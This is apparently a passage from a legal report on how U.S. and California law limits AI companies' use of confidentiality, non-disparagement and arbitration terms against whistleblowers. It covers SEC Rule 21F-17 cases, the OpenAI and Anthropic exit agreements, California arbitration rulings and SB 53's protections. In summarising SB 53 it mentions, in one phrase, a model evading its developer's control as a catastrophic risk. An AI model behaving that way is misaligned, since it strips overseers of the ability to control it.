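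| EFAA | Any employer | Sexual harassment or assault, and opposing it | Void at the employee's choice, for the whole case in the Ninth and Sixth Circuits |
| 41 U.S.C. § 4712 | Federal contractors and grantees, with an exception for intelligence work | Contract-related misconduct; substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | Disputed; enforceable in the Fifth Circuit |
| 10 U.S.C. § 4701 | Defense Department and NASA contractors | Similar to § 4712 | Disputed, on the same wording |
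| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill, not law) | Private and public companies | AI-related legal violations, security vulnerabilities, substantial and specific dangers | Would be void for claims under the act |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, Article 24 | Public and private employers in the EU | Breaches of EU law in listed areas, including the AI Act | Cannot waive or limit the directive's rights and remedies |

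## SEC Rule 21F-17 and other federal limits on buying silence

An employee who can take her retaliation claim to court can still promise to keep quiet about it, and many do in exchange for severance pay or a settlement. No federal law forbids such promises in general, but federal law protects certain conversations, mostly with government agencies, and a company breaks the law if it tries to pay an employee not to have them.

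The most important of these protections at AI companies so far has been the SEC's Rule 21F-17, in force since August 2011. It forbids "any action to impede" a person who wants to tell SEC staff directly about a suspected breach of securities law. A company that uses a confidentiality agreement to stop such a report, or threatens to, breaks the rule (eCFR). The rule makes an exception for certain information that comes from legal representation of a client (FindLaw), so a company's own lawyers have less freedom to report than its engineers.

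Rule 21F-17 applies to any "person", which includes private companies. A private AI lab can violate securities law because it sells shares to investors and often to its own staff. If an employee tells the SEC that the lab misled investors about its testing during a funding round, she is reporting a possible securities violation, and the lab may not try to stop her.

### Clauses that impede a report

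The SEC's first case under the rule, *In the Matter of KBR, Inc.* (2015), concerned a confidentiality form that KBR, a Houston engineering contractor, had witnesses sign during internal investigations, some of which dealt with possible securities violations. Witnesses agreed not to discuss the interview or its subject "without the prior authorization of the Law Department", and accepted that the company might fire them if they did.

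The SEC found that the wording of KBR's form violated the rule because it required employees to get approval from the company's lawyers before going to the regulator. The agency knew of no employee whom the form had kept from reporting, and KBR had never tried to enforce it. KBR paid $130,000 and agreed to try to contact employees in the United States who had signed the form since the rule took effect. It also added a paragraph telling witnesses that they could report to any government agency without asking or informing the company.

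The SEC has since repeated that a clause can violate the rule even if no one enforces the clause. This is a sensible way to police contracts, because the SEC will probably never hear of an employee who reads the clause and decides not to call.

In 2023 the SEC charged Activision Blizzard, the video game company, over separation agreements that required former employees to notify it if an agency contacted them about a complaint. The SEC accepts anonymous tips, but this requirement would make whistleblowers identify themselves to the company. White & Case's *Time to Review Whistleblower Provisions* reports a settlement of $35 million. That sum also resolved a charge that Activision lacked procedures for tracking workplace complaints, so it doesn't show how much Activision paid over the clause.

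A company can also ask an employee to declare that she has not reported the company. According to the SEC (2023), CBRE, a commercial real estate firm, made this declaration a condition of separation pay between 2011 and 2022. An employee who had already gone to the SEC could lie, reveal her report by refusing to sign, or give up the money. CBRE paid $375,000, rewrote its forms and contacted more than 800 people who had signed.

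Companies have most often faced enforcement over waivers of whistleblower awards. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, a person whose original information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million can receive 10 to 30 per cent of what the SEC collects. If the SEC collected $20 million because of Joan's report, her award would be between $2 million and $6 million. A waiver would leave her free to report but remove the financial reward for risking her career.

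The SEC applied this reasoning to a private company in September 2023. Monolith Resources, an energy and technology company in Nebraska, had an agreement that preserved departing employees' right to take part in government investigations "but not the right to recover money damages" (quoted in the National Law Review). The SEC (2023) fined Monolith $225,000, after taking into account that the company had told former employees they could still collect awards.

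Among these cases, the largest penalty for the clauses alone involved agreements with customers. J.P. Morgan Securities asked retail clients to sign a confidential release when it gave them a credit or settlement of more than $1,000. The release let clients answer questions from the SEC but barred them from contacting it on their own initiative. The SEC would rarely know whom to ask, so the permission had little effect. The firm paid $18 million, and the releases affected hundreds of clients, according to the SEC's *J.P. Morgan to Pay $18 Million for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2024). This wording would have the same defect in a settlement with an engineer.

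On September 9, 2024, the SEC settled with seven public companies. All seven had used agreements that expressly allowed employees to file complaints with the government but waived their right to whistleblower awards. Two had also used consulting agreements that permitted disclosure to agencies only when a law or court order required it, and only after notice to the company, according to Davis Polk's *SEC brings whistleblower enforcement actions against seven companies*. The SEC had not brought a case over a consulting agreement before. This matters for AI labs because they also use outside contractors to test models.

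The fines depended mainly on how many agreements each company had signed. The Associated Press' *SEC settles with 7 companies it says violated whistleblower protection rules* lists $1,386,000 for Acadia Healthcare, $692,250 for the software company AppFolio, $399,750 for the clothing group a.k.a. Brands, $312,000 for the credit bureau TransUnion, $156,000 for LSB Industries, $75,000 for IDEX and $19,500 for Smart for Life. Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from the SEC's Latest Enforcement Sweep* points out that the SEC did not allege in any of these cases that a company had enforced a clause or that an employee had stayed silent because of one.

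Companies could argue that this goes beyond the rule's wording. An employee who signs a waiver can still "communicate" with the SEC, and refusing to let the employee profit from a report hardly impedes it. The argument seems weak for a consent clause like KBR's and fairly strong for an award waiver, although Congress created the awards to encourage reporting.

Every company in these cases settled, so no court ruled on that argument. The National Law Review found one decision in which a federal court in New York rejected a different argument, that the SEC had exceeded its authority by applying the rule to any "person". That decision does not resolve whether an award waiver impedes a report.

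### Fewer cases in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, the SEC fined the hedge fund manager Two Sigma $90 million. Most of the case concerned weaknesses in the firm's computer investment models that employees had identified years before the firm fixed them. The SEC also found that Two Sigma had made departing employees state that they had filed no complaint with any agency.

The next settlement under Rule 21F-17 came 16 months later. Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026) describes it as the first since January 2025 and the first under the SEC's new chairman, Paul Atkins. In *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc.* (2026), the SEC found that about 148 departing employees had signed agreements waiving whistleblower awards between July 2020 and June 2024. They included senior executives and finance and legal staff, who are well placed to notice fraud. Foot Locker had started removing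 the waiver before the SEC contacted it but had missed some templates. It paid $148,000, or about $1,000 for each agreement.

The case shows that the SEC under Atkins still treats an award waiver as a violation even if it is never enforced. But a fine of that size is unlikely to deter an AI company, which may pay a single engineer several times as much in a year.

Lawyers who advise companies had noticed the change before Foot Locker. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (March 2026) told clients that the SEC had de-emphasised actions under the rule. Morrison Foerster's *Key Takeaways from the SEC's FY 2025 Enforcement Results* lists whistleblower-rule violations among the subjects absent from that year's results. That is broadly right, although the fiscal year, which ran from October 2024 to September 2025, included Two Sigma.

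The SEC's total enforcement actions fell from 583 in fiscal 2024 to 456 in fiscal 2025, according to the National Law Review, and the SEC (2026) reported 348 for fiscal 2026. Some of the decline in whistleblower-rule cases may therefore reflect less enforcement overall. The SEC whistleblower office's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) covers awards, frivolous claims and reasons for denial over seven pages but does not mention Rule 21F-17.

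The SEC still wants tips and pays for them. In fiscal 2025 it awarded more than $60 million to 48 people and received about 27,000 tips, though two people sent about 12,000 of them. Smoak (2026), in *SEC Continues Flood of Whistleblower Awards*, calls the 14 award orders the agency issued between September 22 and 30, 2026, its largest round to date. An employee who reports today can still expect the SEC to consider her for an award, but she can't count on it to take action over a contract that barred her from reporting.

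A company that relies on this is taking a risk. The government generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, so a later SEC could fine a company for agreements it is using now.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI pays its employees partly in equity, which for some is worth far more than their salary. In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked departing employees to sign a release with a non-disparagement clause that had no end date and another clause that forbade them to mention the agreement. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then violated the agreement, could lose vested equity, which they had already earned.

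That is harsher than an ordinary severance agreement. Joan turned down three months' pay that the company had never owed her, but an OpenAI employee who turned down the exit agreement risked losing pay for work already done.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 after losing confidence that it would handle advanced AI responsibly. He did not sign, and said the equity he expected to give up was worth about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. Few people would make that choice, and those who signed could not explain their silence.

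OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded within a day or so of the first report. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents, including some from April 2023 with Altman's signature, that gave OpenAI broad power to cancel former employees' equity. The company could also exclude them from the share sales through which staff turned equity into cash. Altman's signature makes his account harder to accept, though it does not prove that he had read the provision.

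OpenAI reversed the policy the same month. It told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed, and it removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. It also released people from existing non-disparagement promises, except mutual ones. The exception probably covered people who had negotiated their own terms, and OpenAI did not say how many there were.

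Most of the coverage was about criticism in public, which Rule 21F-17 does not protect. In a letter to the SEC's chairman dated July 1, 2024, lawyers for one or more anonymous whistleblowers argued that the agreements had also obstructed reports to the government. The Washington Post published the letter on July 13. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), the law firm's press release, lists four alleged defects:

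- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for telling the SEC about securities violations. Read literally, they treated a truthful report as a breach of contract.
- Employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, which was the problem in KBR's form.
- Employees had to keep the agreements themselves confidential. They could not show the SEC the document that broke its rule.
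- Employees had to waive compensation that Congress meant whistleblowers to receive, as at Monolith.

The lawyers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a nondisclosure agreement, fine the company for each improper agreement, and make it correct its culture of secrecy. They also wanted OpenAI to tell all past and current employees about the violations and their right to report. They argued that OpenAI's changes in May did not remove the need for a penalty, since the SEC had fined KBR even though KBR had corrected its form.

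The SEC had already penalised companies for clauses like these, so the complaint was strong if the lawyers described the agreements accurately. The documents in Vox support the claims about non-disparagement and secrecy, but outsiders cannot check the rest because the complaint to the SEC and its exhibits are confidential. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company's whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures, and that the company had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. A separate policy would help OpenAI's case, but it might not have reassured an employee whose contract said something different.

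Senator Chuck Grassley, who later introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, wrote to Altman on August 1. Grassley (2024) asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive provisions, how many employees had asked since 2023 for permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced in that time. He asked for answers by August 15, along with copies of the new agreements and records of each employee's request.

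The second question was the most useful. If even a few employees had asked for permission, it would show they took the consent requirement seriously, and the SEC has rarely had that kind of evidence. A count of zero would be ambiguous, because employees might have ignored the clause or been too afraid to ask.

On the day of Grassley's letter, Altman wrote publicly that OpenAI had in May voided the non-disparagement terms and its right to cancel vested equity. That largely answers the first question, but no answer to the other two appears to be public.

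The SEC is not known to have penalized OpenAI over these agreements. OpenAI was not among the seven companies that settled in September 2024, and if Debevoise is right that Foot Locker's settlement was the first since January 2025, there were no others between those two dates. The SEC may have investigated and found too little to bring charges, lost interest after the change of administration, or never opened a case. It seldom explains a decision not to bring charges. The known changes to OpenAI's contracts came in May 2024, after press coverage and employee pressure but before the lawyers wrote their letter.

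### Anthropic's non-disparagement terms

Users of LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, then asked whether Anthropic had used similar agreements. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied there in July 2024 that the company had never tied non-disparagement to vested equity, but had included non-disparagement terms by default in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said the company had come to see this as conflicting with its mission and had been removing the terms since June 1.

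McCandlish added that anyone who had signed such a promise was free to say so, and conceded that some earlier agreements had been unclear about this. He also said Anthropic would not enforce the promise against a former employee who wanted to raise safety concerns.

Anthropic's terms were milder than OpenAI's, because an employee who refused to sign lost only the severance offer. But the promise not to enforce the terms covered only safety concerns, and former employees might disagree with the company about what counts as one. Someone who thought Anthropic had misled its customers, for example, could not be sure the promise covered her. McCandlish announced the change only after forum users had raised the matter, a few weeks after the OpenAI story broke. Outsiders would otherwise have had little way of knowing the terms existed.

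### What the rule leaves alone

Rule 21F-17 has no effect on arbitration agreements, so Joan would still have to arbitrate her retaliation claim even if her severance agreement contained every clause the SEC has penalised. A separate statute keeps Sarbanes-Oxley retaliation claims in court. Joan also could not expect to win damages from the company under Rule 21F-17, because enforcing it is the SEC's job.

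The rest of her agreement would most likely survive too. In the cases described here, the SEC made companies pay, fix their forms or notify the people who had signed. It did not cancel releases or reopen settlements. Joan would be free to talk to the SEC, but she would not get her job back or recover the claims she had given up.

Rule 21F-17 protects only an employee's communication with the SEC, so a company can pay her not to speak to the press or the public without violating it. In 2025 an arbitrator ordered a former Meta executive to stop promoting her memoir because of a non-disparagement promise in her severance agreement, and the rule would not have helped her.

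Joan's report to the SEC must concern a possible violation of securities law. If she wrote only that the model could help someone make a pathogen, her report would have no obvious connection to investors, and the company could argue that the rule did not cover it. California's SB 53 limits contracts that block certain reports about AI dangers, but it is a state law with its own conditions.

A report to the SEC is also unlikely to inform the public unless the agency brings a case, because it normally investigates in private.

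### Trade secrets, harassment and the labour board

Three other federal laws limit what a company can do to an employee who speaks, each in a narrow area.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives whistleblowers immunity under federal and state trade secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They can also include a secret in a court filing made under seal. Joan could therefore give her lawyer the results of the shortened tests so that the lawyer could assess whether the company had broken the law, but she could not post them online.

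This immunity covers more subjects than Rule 21F-17 because the suspected violation can be of any law, but an immune employee may still have to pay for months of litigation. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. The federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case at the start because the employee first had to prove facts showing that the immunity applied. A company may also try to sue for breach of a confidentiality contract instead, because the statute refers to liability under trade secret law.

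Employers must describe the immunity in any contract with an employee that governs confidential information, or refer to a policy that does. An employer that omits the notice can still sue, but it cannot recover extra damages or legal fees under the federal act.

The Speak Out Act of 2022 bars courts from enforcing a nondisclosure or non-disparagement clause in a sexual harassment or assault dispute if the parties agreed to the clause before the dispute arose. Unlike Rule 21F-17, the Act protects speaking to anyone, including the press. The SpaceX engineers who objected to Elon Musk's posts might benefit from it if the company tried to use agreements they signed when hired to stop them from discussing harassment. The Act doesn't cover a settlement they sign after the dispute arises, and it would not help Joan.

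The broadest of the three limits, at least on paper, comes from the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the right of most private-sector employees to act together over pay and working conditions. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), a Michigan hospital had offered 11 permanently furloughed employees severance agreements that barred them from disclosing the terms or making statements that could harm the hospital's image. The Board ruled that merely offering such an agreement was illegal, because signing it meant giving up the right to discuss working conditions with other employees, the union and the public.

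*McLaren Macomb* has since lost much of its force. In September 2024 the Sixth Circuit upheld the finding against the hospital but took no position on whether the Board was right to overturn its earlier, more lenient precedents. In February 2025 the Board's acting general counsel, who decides which cases to prosecute, withdrew guidance based on a broad reading of the decision. The decision was still Board precedent at the start of 2026, but the Board has often reversed such decisions when its majority changes.

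The law also excludes managers and most supervisors, so the head of an AI safety team probably has no protection. It covers employees who act together about their own working conditions, but Joan objected alone, and to a risk to the public. If she and four colleagues had complained that the rushed schedule forced them to work through the night, their case would be much stronger.

### A sample clause, marked up

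Suppose the company had put the following confidentiality clause in Joan's severance agreement. The wording is invented, but most of the unlawful sentences closely follow ones the SEC has penalised companies for using. The second column assumes she wants to report a possible securities violation.

| Wording | Under federal law | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Employee will not disclose the Company's confidential information, including model evaluations, to any third party." | Unlawful on its own | The SEC is a third party. The sentence needs an exception for reports to government agencies. |
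| "Employee may respond to an inquiry from a government agency but will not initiate contact." | Unlawful | J.P. Morgan Securities put the same limit on its clients. |
| "Employee will give the Company five days' notice before any disclosure to an agency." | Unlawful | Notice exposes the whistleblower. The SEC penalised similar terms in September 2024. |
| "Employee confirms that she has filed no complaint against the Company with any agency." | Unlawful | CBRE and Two Sigma required the same declaration. |
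| "Employee may take part in an investigation but waives any resulting award." | Unlawful in the SEC's view | Monolith and Foot Locker paid for such waivers. Both settled, so no court ruled on the point in their cases. |
| "Employee will not criticise the Company to journalists or on social media." | Lawful under Rule 21F-17 | The rule protects only communication with the SEC. *McLaren Macomb* may forbid the sentence if Joan is not a supervisor. |
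| "Employee releases all claims arising from her employment." | Generally lawful | The rule does not stop her from settling her own claims. |
| "Nothing in this agreement prevents Employee from reporting possible violations of law to any agency, without the Company's permission or knowledge, or from receiving an award." | Lawful | It supplies the exception missing from the first sentence. |

The last sentence, which tells employees they can go to the government, does not make the whole clause lawful. The seven companies that settled in September 2024 had also told employees this, and the SEC fined them because other sentences took away part of that right. Davis Polk advises companies to remove notice requirements and waivers of whistleblower awards, and to repeat the exception wherever a non-disparagement or cooperation clause might seem to override it.

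To fix the agreement, the company would delete the second through fifth sentences and add the trade secret notice. Joan could then give the SEC the test results and describe what the company had told investors. If a reporter asked her why she had left, she still could not criticise the company.

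## California law on arbitration clauses and secret settlements

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California, which has tried for years to keep workplace disputes from being resolved in secret. The state has had little success in keeping claims out of arbitration, because the Federal Arbitration Act (FAA) overrides state laws that single arbitration out. It has had more success in stopping companies from hiding facts through settlements, which the FAA does not regulate.

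### The defeated ban on forced arbitration

In 2015 and again in 2018, the California legislature passed a bill to stop employers from making arbitration a condition of employment. Governor Jerry Brown vetoed both bills and wrote that the second "plainly violates federal law". His successor, Gavin Newsom, signed a very similar bill, AB 51, which was due to take effect in January 2020.

AB 51 made it a crime for an employer to require workers to give up their right to sue under the Labor Code or the Fair Employment and Housing Act (FEHA), the state's anti-discrimination law. It also banned agreements that bound employees unless they opted out. The Labor Code contains California's main whistleblower statute, so the ban would have covered the agreement that Joan Keller, the fired safety engineer, signed when the company hired her.

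The legislature knew that the FAA would override a law voiding mandatory arbitration agreements, so it left them enforceable. Joan's company could have committed a misdemeanour by making her sign an agreement and still used it to send her case to arbitration. Legislators hoped the law would survive because it regulated only how employers obtained agreements.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued, and a federal judge blocked AB 51. The Ninth Circuit upheld that order by two votes to one in *Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta* (2023). Judge Ikuta wrote that the FAA forbids states to discourage people from forming arbitration agreements, just as it forbids states to void them afterwards. Judge Lucero dissented, writing that arbitration is supposed to rest on consent and that AB 51 only made sure the consent was real. The same three judges had upheld most of the law in 2021,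 but one of them later changed sides.

Joan could not have refused the agreement and kept the job, so Lucero had a point. But the same was true of most of the papers she signed that day, and California had not made it a crime to require the others. After *Bonta*, a new California whistleblower law would probably fail in the same way if it banned mandatory arbitration of the claims it created.

### Agreements that are too one-sided

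California judges can still refuse to enforce an unconscionable arbitration agreement, because unconscionability is a defence to any contract. The California Court of Appeal applied that defence in *Stoker v. Blue Origin, LLC* (2026), so a safety complaint stayed in open court.

Craig Stoker joined Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, in August 2020 as a senior director. By his account, the recruiter told him the employment agreement contained standard terms and that "everybody always signs". The company fired him in October 2022 after he complained repeatedly about its safety practices. His lawsuit included claims of retaliation, discrimination and harassment, and alleged that colleagues had ignored his safety complaints because they thought he should "man up". His agreement required him to arbitrate claims including "whistleblower claims".

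The judges found four of its terms unfair:

- It covered any dispute between Stoker and Blue Origin, its affiliates or their staff, whether or not it concerned his job. He would have had to arbitrate even if debris from one of the company's rockets had damaged his house.
- It sent the claims an employee usually brings to arbitration, but let the parties go to court over trade secrets and confidentiality, where the company would usually be the one suing.
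- It gave up the right to a jury even for claims that stayed in court. California does not enforce such a waiver if the parties agreed to it before a dispute arose.
- It barred Stoker from suing on behalf of others, including on behalf of the state.

A court that finds an unfair term can strike it out and enforce the rest, as one did in Naymon Frank's case against Tesla. The Blue Origin judges thought they might have been able to strike out the last two terms, but fixing the first two would have meant writing new ones, which the California Supreme Court had barred courts from doing in *Armendariz v. Foundation Health Psychcare Services* (2000). In *Ramirez v. Charter Communications* (2024), the same court added that the more unfair terms an agreement contains, the less likely it is that a judge should enforce the rest. Otherwise an employer could include unfair terms knowing that, at worst,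 a judge would remove them. Stoker's whole agreement therefore failed, and his retaliation claim stayed in court with the others.

Joan would also have to show that the way she came to sign was unfair. *Ramirez* refers to economic pressure on "all but the most sought-after employees", and an AI lab could argue that its engineers are among the most sought-after. But California courts have found that even well-paid employees, including a Supercuts executive and a lawyer employed by Amgen, had signed take-it-or-leave-it contracts, although the unfairness in the lawyer's case was slight. Whether the employee could have changed the arbitration clause matters more than pay. A researcher who had two rival offers when she negotiated the clause would have a hard time arguing that it was unconscionable.

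AI companies also have new engineers sign a separate confidentiality agreement, and its defects can become part of the argument over the arbitration clause. Axelrad (2026), a lawyer, describes how the employee in *Fuentes v. Empire Nissan* had less than five minutes to review an arbitration agreement in small, blurry print. She later signed two confidentiality agreements that appeared to let only the employer take certain claims to court. The Blue Origin judges quoted the California Supreme Court's February 2026 opinion in her case when they condemned the company's "one-sided carveout".

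Tesla did better in *Wise v. Tesla Motors*, decided in December 2025. The trial judge had read a former employee's arbitration and nondisclosure agreements together, found unconscionable terms in the nondisclosure agreement, and refused to order arbitration. The appeals court cut those terms and enforced the arbitration agreement. K&L Gates' *California Court of Appeal Affirms Severability of Collateral NDA Provisions* (2026), a note for employers, interprets the decision to mean that judges should strike defects that do not taint the arbitration itself. Another employer won in *Santana v. Studebaker Health Care Center* (2026) even though three of its arbitration documents appeared to conflict, according to the law firm Proskauer (2026).

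A careful employer can avoid most of this. Blue Origin could correct all four terms for future hires, and a lab that copied the corrected version could probably send Joan's claim to arbitration. Stoker's victory also settled only where his case belongs. When the appeals court ruled in April 2026, he had been litigating for more than two years, and no court had decided whether Blue Origin fired him for complaining about safety.

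### When the company doesn't pay the arbitrator

Employers that insist on arbitration usually have to pay for it, and some have stalled cases by not paying. In one example that California legislators discussed, 2,800 Chipotle workers had to arbitrate individually, the company failed to pay its share of the filing fees, and after six years no arbitrator had heard any of the claims.

The legislature responded in 2019 by requiring the party that drafted the agreement to pay each of the arbitrator's invoices within 30 days of the due date, unless the agreement sets a different period. If that party misses the deadline, the employee may take the case back to court.

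Dana Hohenshelt tried to do this in a retaliation case. He worked in sanitation for Golden State Foods and alleged that the company fired him in April 2020 for reporting that a colleague was being sexually harassed. The case went to JAMS, where the company paid a $7,000 deposit and, in the summer of 2022, received invoices for $32,300 and $11,760. It had paid neither in full by September 30, and Hohenshelt asked to return to court. Golden State paid shortly afterwards. Its lawyer said he had not known about the invoices, which arrived after the arbitrator had announced she would be away and while he was preparing for paternity leave.

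Several lower courts had enforced the deadline regardless of why a company was late. Five of the California Supreme Court's seven justices rejected that reading in *Hohenshelt v. Superior Court* (2025). A company now loses its right to arbitrate only if its failure to pay on time was wilful, grossly negligent or fraudulent. The court concluded that the FAA does not override the deadline when it is interpreted this way, because ordinary contract law also forgives an honest mistake. Inside Class Actions' *CA Supreme Court Smooths Edges of Arbitration Invoice Payment Statute* (2025) notes that federal trial judges remain divided over whether the FAA overrides the deadline.

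The decision probably saved the statute, but it made the deadline much less useful to employees. Joan could no longer get back to court just by showing that the company missed the deadline. She would have to argue about what the company's lawyers knew and intended. A well-funded AI lab also has little reason to risk its right to arbitrate by paying a bill of this size late.

### Claims that belong to the state

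An employee's arbitration agreement does not bind the government. In 2023 a California appeals court let the state seek money for Uber and Lyft drivers in open court, even though the drivers had agreed to arbitrate.

California also lets employees sue on its behalf. Under the Private Attorneys General Act (PAGA), an employee can seek civil penalties for Labor Code violations that she and her co-workers have suffered, and most of the money goes to the state. Employers cannot make employees give up this right entirely in advance, so the waiver in Stoker's agreement counted against Blue Origin even though he had not brought a PAGA claim. In 2022, however, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Viking River Cruises v. Moriana* that an employer can send the part of the suit about violations the employee herself suffered to arbitration.

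Some employees have since filed "headless" suits, which concern only what happened to their co-workers and so leave nothing for an arbitrator to decide. In Daily Journal's *Battle over headless PAGA cases lands before California Supreme Court*, a lawyer for one of the employees counted seven appeals court rulings on these suits, four for workers and three for companies. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) says employers may be unable to enforce arbitration agreements in most PAGA cases if the California Supreme Court allows headless suits. The court agreed to decide the question in *Leeper v. Shipt*. In May 2026 it was still holding another case until that decision, according to GMSR's *Shin v. Aya Healthcare* (2026).

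If the company had fired Joan and four colleagues over the same objection, a PAGA suit could help somewhat because it might put all five dismissals into one public complaint. It would not get any of them reinstated or compensated for losing their jobs.

California's attorney general may have a more direct way to bring the facts of Joan's case into court. SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If Joan's company had promised six weeks of biosecurity tests in its framework and then stopped after nine days, the attorney general could sue it for up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can bring such a case, and it would be about the missing tests rather than Joan's firing, though the tests may matter more to outsiders.

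### Facts and amounts in a settlement

California has two main laws against secret settlements of workplace disputes. The first, Code of Civil Procedure section 1001, comes from SB 820, a 2018 bill passed after the #MeToo movement drew attention to settlements that hid sexual misconduct. It originally covered sexual assault, sexual harassment and workplace discrimination based on sex. In 2021, SB 331 extended it to all workplace harassment and discrimination prohibited by the Fair Employment and Housing Act (FEHA), including harassment and discrimination based on race, religion, disability or age. Section 1001 also covers retaliation for reporting or opposing such treatment.

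Under section 1001, a settlement cannot stop either side from disclosing factual information related to one of these claims. Any clause that would do so is void, and a judge may not approve an order with the same effect. The employee can ask to keep her identity secret, unless a government body is a party to the settlement. The company can keep the settlement amount secret.

This protection applies only to a claim the employee filed in a lawsuit or with an administrative agency, and an arbitration demand is ordinarily neither. An employee who goes to arbitration without first complaining to the state's Civil Rights Department may therefore lose a right to speak that she would have kept by suing first, even if a judge had then sent her lawsuit to arbitration. Most people with a FEHA claim do file with the department, because they must do so before they can sue.

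The second law, *Government Code § 12964.5*, covers documents an employee signs to get or keep a job, to receive a raise or bonus, or when leaving. A severance agreement may not prohibit the employee from disclosing information about unlawful acts in the workplace. These acts include harassment, discrimination, and "any other conduct that the employee has reasonable cause to believe is unlawful", so the law covers much more conduct than section 1001.

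If a severance agreement contains a non-disparagement clause, or any other term that limits what a departing employee can disclose about workplace conditions, it must include a statement in substantially the form the statute sets out. The statement must make clear that she remains free to talk about harassment, discrimination and anything else at work that she reasonably believes is against the law. The company must tell her that she has a right to consult a lawyer and give her at least five business days to do so. She can sign sooner, but the company may not pressure her to do so by threatening to withdraw the offer or by paying more for a quick signature.

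The company can still keep the severance amount secret and protect trade secrets and other confidential information that does not involve unlawful acts in the workplace. It can also obtain a full release of the employee's claims.

Section 12964.5 does not apply to a negotiated settlement of a FEHA claim that the employee has already filed in court, with an agency, in arbitration or through the company's internal complaint process. If the employee went to court or an agency, section 1001 applies instead. If she only complained to human resources, or only filed for arbitration, neither law appears to apply, based on its wording. If an engineer reports racial harassment internally, hires a lawyer and settles before filing anything outside the company, her settlement could probably require her to keep quiet about the harassment. This is a strange gap, since both laws are meant to prevent such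 secrecy, and it gives a company that wants secrecy a reason to settle early.

Business groups opposed SB 331, arguing that nondisclosure agreements help avoid legal disputes and can be in everyone's interest, according to *SB 331 (Leyva)*, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill. A company that cannot buy silence may offer less or refuse to settle. But the law still lets it keep the amount confidential, which is important to a company worried about encouraging other claims.

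### California's general whistleblower laws

Labor Code section 1102.5 protects employees in every industry who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of federal, state or local law. They can report to a government or law enforcement agency, to a person with authority over them, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the violation. The employer may not retaliate for such reports or have a rule or policy that prevents them.

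A whistleblower can be wrong about the law and still be protected, as long as the belief was reasonable. Manuel Contreras told his employer, a produce company, that it was breaking the state's Equal Pay Act by paying him less than colleagues who did similar work. He had misunderstood the act, which covers pay differences based on sex, race or ethnicity. According to Proskauer, an appeals court still upheld his whistleblower verdict in 2025, holding that a man with a tenth-grade education had reasonable cause for his belief. A court might expect a better understanding of the law from an engineer with a doctorate, especially one whose job included compliance. Joan would still have to name a law she thought the company was breaking, and she did not do that when she said only that the testing was too short.

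Section 1102.5 does not protect a conversation with a journalist. Labor Code section 232.5 may protect one in some cases, because it lets employees disclose information about working conditions and does not restrict whom they tell. It does not let them disclose trade secrets or other proprietary information. Section 232.5 could protect Joan if she told a reporter that her team had worked through three weekends to meet the release date. The results of the tests they ran are probably not "working conditions."

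### Whistleblowers under SB 53

The whistleblower provisions of the California Legislature's *SB 53* were written for AI companies, and they offer substantial protection but have a narrow scope. The main protections apply to "frontier developers", companies that train models using more than a set, very large amount of computing power. "Large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have additional duties.

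The law protects a "covered employee", defined as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Joan's job probably qualifies her. A software engineer who came across the same test results while fixing a database probably would not qualify, and neither would a contractor.

A covered employee can make a report if she has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a "catastrophic risk", or that the company has violated SB 53. For a large developer, violations include failing to follow its own safety framework. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in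 one of a few listed ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

This second kind of report is likely to be much easier to make, because Joan could compare the company's published promise with its test log and would not have to predict 50 casualties.

A covered employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists, outside researchers, legislators, or colleagues without that authority.

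A frontier developer may not enter into or enforce a contract that prevents such a report. It also may not enter into one that prevents a covered employee from making a disclosure protected by section 1102.5. A nondisclosure clause that required Joan to get permission before calling the attorney general would break the law even if nobody ever enforced it. A clause that forbade her to call a newspaper would not violate SB 53.

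If the company retaliates and Joan sues, she has to show by a preponderance of the evidence that her report was a contributing factor. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing for legitimate reasons even if she had not made the report. That is hard to prove when an employer cites poor performance six weeks after a written objection. If she wins, the court can order the company to pay her legal fees.

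She can also ask a court for a temporary order while the case is pending. The judge must consider how her treatment might frighten other covered employees, and an appeal does not suspend the order. Temporary orders may be the most valuable part of the remedy, because a dismissed safety engineer could win her case long after the model she objected to had been replaced.

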